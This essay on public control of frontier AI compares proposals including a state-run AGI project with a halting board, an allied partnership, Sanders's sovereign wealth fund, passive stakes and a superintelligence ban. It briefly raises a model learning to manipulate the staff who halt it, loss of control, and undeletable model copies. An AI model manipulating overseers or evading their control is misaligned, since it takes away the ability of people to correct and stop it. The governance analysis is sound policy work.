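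But Gibson was already accountable when someone shot at his house. He had explained his position in public, and voters could remove him at the next election. Officials who answer for AI are easier to vote out than an anonymous algorithm, but they are also easier for an attacker to find. If the president and cabinet were too well protected to attack, attackers could target local officials, junior staff and contractors instead.

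The effect of a government takeover on people who fear extinction from AI would depend on its purpose, as would their support for it. If the purpose were to beat China, they could lose all hope of a lawful solution, because the government that could have restrained the companies would be competing to build AI itself.

Anger about surveillance would probably grow under almost any takeover. Veilleux-Lepage notes that people on both the far left and the far right oppose surveillance by AI. Many people would assume that a government with direct control of the best models was using them to read private messages, and secrecy would make this hard to disprove. The destroyed license-plate cameras suggest that some people already consider surveillance technology worth attacking.

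A takeover could also close the channels that opponents of data centers now use. The Justice Department has already argued that Elon Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security, according to Abrams. A president who had taken over the industry might say the same about every data center and ask Congress to override local zoning. If Congress agreed, residents who had won a moratorium by 23 votes to 1 would find that their council no longer had a say. Most would probably sue, protest or give up. But they would have a new grievance against the federal government, and anyone who had argued that voting was useless would have a much better example.

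## Designs for public control and their safeguards

Plans for public control of AI range from a single state-run project to a ban on the most powerful systems. No government has adopted any of them. They are still useful evidence, because anyone who writes such a plan has to decide who is in charge, who can overrule them, what outsiders can see and when the arrangement ends. Most of the plans are vague about at least one of these.

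### A state-run project that its staff could stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a US government project that has taken over AGI development, without arguing for or against such a project. The main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would create by law. Its members could be chosen much like those of the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board could forbid the project to train a larger model or deploy a new one.

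The board would vote before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more data, systems or computing power. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step was safe), and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so she expects the project would have to pause. A president who had set up the project to beat China might not accept a pause.

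Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, as workers can on a Toyota production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide when to resume. A saboteur on the staff could therefore stop a run for only about an hour without senior approval. The president could also order a halt.

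The public would see much less than the board would. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise. If the project were a defense contract, the Pentagon's existing inspector general would report on it to Congress twice a year, and the public would get those reports within 60 days, with secret material removed. Staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names confidential.

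The biggest gap in this design is that the board would rule on whether a model was safe, but not on how the government used it. The president could use a model that had passed every test to spy on opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it out of her paper, apart from recommending an emergency plan in case insiders attempt a coup. She also sets no date for the project to end.

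### Sharing the project with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. Belfield's model is the program that built the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies shared the cost and got some access to the technology. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. The US government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies would have no vote, but they could object or leave.

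The right to leave gives the allies some leverage because the United States depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. But Belfield doubts that the allies could easily build a rival project, since those in East Asia rely on American forces to defend them against China. Their veto would therefore be weak when an American president was most determined.

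The partnership would start with a pilot project and build a larger computing cluster every year or two if things went well. Chipmakers would give the partnership first claim on their newest chips, and private companies could buy them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Belfield would not ban companies from training the largest models, and they would also profit from the partnership's work. He thinks outright nationalization would cost trillions of dollars if the government paid for it and would meet fierce legal and political opposition if it did not.

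Voters in several countries would hear about such an expensive program, so it could not be as secret as the Manhattan Project. The program has no end date, but each new cluster would need a new funding decision, giving members a regular chance to stop.

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgment, and he does not claim that they settle the debate. The allied project's low ranking on feasibility matters because a government that decided in a hurry to take control of AI would probably act without allies.

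### Half the shares, or a few with no votes

Senator Sanders's bill is the most detailed of these plans. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, as published by his office, would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or large models. These companies would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the public fund. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half of the company instead of all of it.

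The fund would receive half of every class of share, including founders' shares with extra votes. It could therefore block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders' votes, but could not pass one alone. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party, but four is a majority, so a party that controlled Congress and the White House could also control the commission.

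The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months, a stricter disclosure rule than any in the other plans. But the fund looks permanent. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists no end date, companies would owe the fund an equal number of shares whenever they issued new ones, and the annual payouts could never require it to sell its holdings.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Public stakes have wider support, though. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had also proposed them, without saying how the government would use them. The Congressional Research Service has warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS (2026), presumably because the owners would not be paid for giving up half of their companies.

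The main objection to public shareholding is that the state would own the companies it regulates. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could start by paying out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 to everyone in America. If a regulator then ordered companies to withdraw the leading models because of a dangerous flaw, and AI shares fell by half, the payment would eventually fall to about $500. Millions of voters would then have a reason to be angry with the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and policed an industry, but it did not make payments to the public.

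The bill directs the fund's board representatives to put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit when they conflict, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that this would leave other shareholders with no remedy. It also argues that representatives with identical goals on the boards of rival companies would tend to coordinate those companies, even though the bill forbids it.

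Kalash would address the conflict by making the public stake passive. A separate fund would hold perhaps 1% to 5% of a company in return for public help such as computing power or energy. The ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no say over the fund. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would have only financial duties. The company would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or safety rules, and no promise of a bailout. The government would buy AI through open tenders with audit trails, so outsiders could check for favoritism.

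A passive stake would keep the owner and the regulator apart. It would give the public a share of the money but no power over what a company trains or releases. The company would still make those decisions, subject to whatever safety laws applied to everyone. A 3% stake could still influence politicians who wanted its value to grow. Kalash does not say when the state should sell.

American Action Forum also warns that public ownership would slow innovation. It expects investors to put less money into companies about to lose half their value to a tax, and suppliers to compete for the government's favor instead of making better products. The $200 million threshold could also give growing companies good reason to keep their sales just below it. These predictions are reasonable, but the article offers no measurements to support them. Supporters of the bill can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic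 have both proposed public wealth funds, though neither proposed giving up half of its shares. People who think AI is advancing too fast will also see a slowdown as a benefit.

### Waiting for the companies to fail

Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. The government would then split each company, moving its researchers into national laboratories overseen by Congress and turning its data centers into regulated local or regional utilities, like those that supply water. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

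A takeover after a collapse would have some political advantages. The owners of a failed company have little left to defend, so they would have less reason to fight it, and users would probably be glad to keep a working chatbot. Schneier and Sanders rule out a "golden parachute" for executives and investors, which might also reassure readers of Ackerman's column who were angry at the thought of a bailout.

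The staff would be harder to please, because their pay would fall to civil service levels. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave, and hope the rest would welcome a return to the companies' original mission of developing AI in the public interest. But they also expect the laboratories to give up on AGI, which many of these researchers joined to build. They promise open and transparent models but don't say who could veto a release or how public ownership might end. Their plan also has no provision for a company that is both dangerous and profitable, and Anthropic's record stock market debut in November suggests that investors have not yet given up on AI companies.

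### Control by prohibition

In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on building or using superintelligent AI. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

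The new agency would make the decisions, and a board of experts would advise it but could not overrule it. The summary mentions no duty to publish evidence. The pause would end once the agency was running and had clear rules. A president could therefore end the pause early by appointing people who would write weak rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving the agency half-staffed.

The definition of superintelligence would cause trouble immediately. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The agency's first big decision could therefore be whether to destroy a product that people were already using. A law that applied to existing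 products would be much more disruptive than one that only stopped companies from training the next model.

A ban would avoid one serious danger of a state-run project, because the government would have no superintelligence of its own to misuse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated a US national project as a high risk for loss of control of AI, war and authoritarian rule, and a low risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors. They rated an internationally coordinated halt as a low risk for all of these except authoritarian rule, which they rated medium. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, so their ratings mainly explain why they prefer one. The halt they rated would also be international from the start, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would pause American companies first and seek agreements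 with other countries.

### A race that could defeat its own purpose

The usual argument against any pause is that China would get ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this argument against its supporters. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then describe three dangers that follow for a country that races to build it:

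- A rival would have good reason to attack the project's data centers before it was too late.
- AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it.
- The few people who controlled it could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones, a danger that Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes in detail.

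Belfield argues that an allied project would have a clear enough lead to take its time over safety. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, that lead would also tempt China to attack, because China would expect to lose the race. A close race would be less likely to provoke an attack but would leave no time for caution. Belfield's partial answer is that a president would struggle to plan a surprise attack without allies noticing, and that the project could show China edited versions of its risk assessments. This might calm China's fears of a sudden attack, but China could still fear permanent inferiority.

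Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with scores. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability p. Its average scores are then:

- holding back: 10p
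- racing: 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better when 10p is greater than p + 1, that is, when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, the United States would need only a little confidence in China for holding back to be the better choice.

But the conclusion depends on the scores, which are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back before holding back itself. And if officials thought they could win the race and keep control of the result, they might score racing alone at 12, and would then race even if they were certain that China would hold back. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can win such a race safely, which is a question outside game theory.

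### What to hide and what to publish

The case for secrecy is that a model's weights are extremely valuable and easy to steal. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security that could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Better security would require strict vetting, limits on travel and work in cramped, windowless rooms, and fewer people would know what the project was doing.

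In a 2025 essay against training AGI in secret, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that doing so would be unsafe and unethical. Making the AI safe would depend on a small group of overworked insiders, without the thousands of outside scientists who might have spotted their mistakes. A few executives or officials could also gain enormous power before anyone else knew that the AI existed. Foreign spies would probably find out anyway, so secrecy might keep only the public from knowing. The Manhattan Project fits this last point, since Soviet agents knew about it years before the American public did.

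Openness has risks too. If the project published its methods, rivals could copy them. News of a breakthrough could start a panic, or lead another country to attack while it still could. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar problem in arms control, where inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a country is keeping its promises, but a country that shows them too much makes itself vulnerable.

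Secrecy can also make a race worse. Belfield blames it for some of the Cold War panics in which American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles. Hardly anyone outside the government could check the figures. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the officials who estimate China's progress to be separate from the people building the AI, because the builders could exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

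A government can keep some parts of an AI project secret and publish others. It has good reason to hide the weights, the training methods and the details of its defenses, but much less reason to hide the project's existence, purpose and legal basis, who is in charge, and how many times the board has voted to stop it. Publishing these facts would not help anyone build a model. Nor would publishing the procedure for the US government's voluntary testing scheme, which remains unpublished.

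Test results are harder to disclose. A statement that a model was found in testing to help with making biological weapons could tell terrorists which model to steal, but without it the public would not know why the government had intervened. Independent reviewers with security clearances could read the full results and tell the public whether they agreed with the government's conclusion. This would work best if some of them belonged to the opposition party. The reviewers could catch mistakes and lies, but they could not consent on everyone else's behalf, and people who distrust the government might also distrust anyone it had cleared.

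### Acting too early or too late

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett prefers to restrain it by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Such a limit works only while training a dangerous model requires a large, visible data center. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years; at the fastest, it would take fewer than 30 in two years.

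Restraint would be much harder once a dangerous model exists, because companies make many copies of a model while training it, and nobody knows how to prove that they have deleted them all. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may also run on just a few. A government that seized a company after it had built such a model could therefore never be sure that it had seized every copy.

Political support for a halt could disappear too. Barnett expects people to rely on AI more and more at work, in medicine and for companionship, so they would lose more from a halt each year. Investors will have spent large sums on the assumption that progress continues, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. He adds that lost jobs or a serious attack could instead increase public support for a halt. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger, or when it will be too late to halt.

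A government that acts early may have to do so before most people see any need for it. If its policy works, no disaster will show that it was needed, and people could reasonably suspect that the danger had been an excuse.

Barnett proposes starting with steps that impose little burden now and keep stronger ones possible. Governments would track advanced chips, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers, develop ways to monitor data centers, and talk to China. If they later decided on a halt, people could keep using existing models as long as those were safe. Such a halt would be much easier to accept than losing models already in use, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

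This is probably the best available compromise, and polls suggest that the American public would accept more than these first steps. But small firms and hobbyists might resent one of them. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large companies instead, which could look like a favor to those companies. Chile's truck owners showed how much trouble a government can cause itself by frightening people who own only a little.

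Congress could also agree in advance on what would trigger a halt, so that the public could debate it before an emergency. But researchers do not yet have tests good enough to show exactly when a model has become too dangerous. Congress could therefore set the trigger too low and halt harmless models, or set it too high and fail to halt dangerous ones.

### How the designs compare

The table scores each design on safeguards that political theory and past takeovers suggest are important. The scores are based on each design as written and don't account for whether a real government would follow it.

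| Design | Legislation | Compensation | Outside review | Disclosure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | Yes, for the board | Not discussed | Strong on safety, weak on how the government uses AI | Partial | None |
| Allied partnership | Not specified | Companies share the profits | Partial: allies can object or leave | Partial | None, but regular funding decisions |
| Senator Sanders's wealth fund | Yes | None | Partial: Senate confirms commissioners | Strong | None in the summary |
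| Passive stakes | Partial: relies on general laws | Public help in return for shares | Strong: independent regulators and courts | Partial | None |
| National laboratories | Needed, but not drafted | Little or none | Partial: Congress | Promised without details | None |
| Superintelligence ban | Yes | None mentioned | Weak: board only advises | None mentioned | For the pause, but with no date |

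None of the six designs has a fixed end date. That makes sense for a ban but is a strange omission for a state-run project, since the promise to return the railroads after the First World War helped people accept the government taking them over. A deadline would be easy to write into a design, but outside reviewers would also need the power to stop the project before it built anything that let the government ignore the deadline.

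Some of the designs could also work together. Congress could ban the most dangerous systems, give power over the rest to a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, and hold a small passive stake in the companies.

A design could score highly and still fail to win public acceptance. Of these six designs, pollsters appear to have tested only the stock tax in any detail, and they described it in favorable terms. People's reactions would also depend on things no design can specify, such as which president announced it and whether they had recently lost a job to AI. Researchers at a company might welcome a board that could stop a dangerous training run, but still resign rather than work in the windowless rooms.
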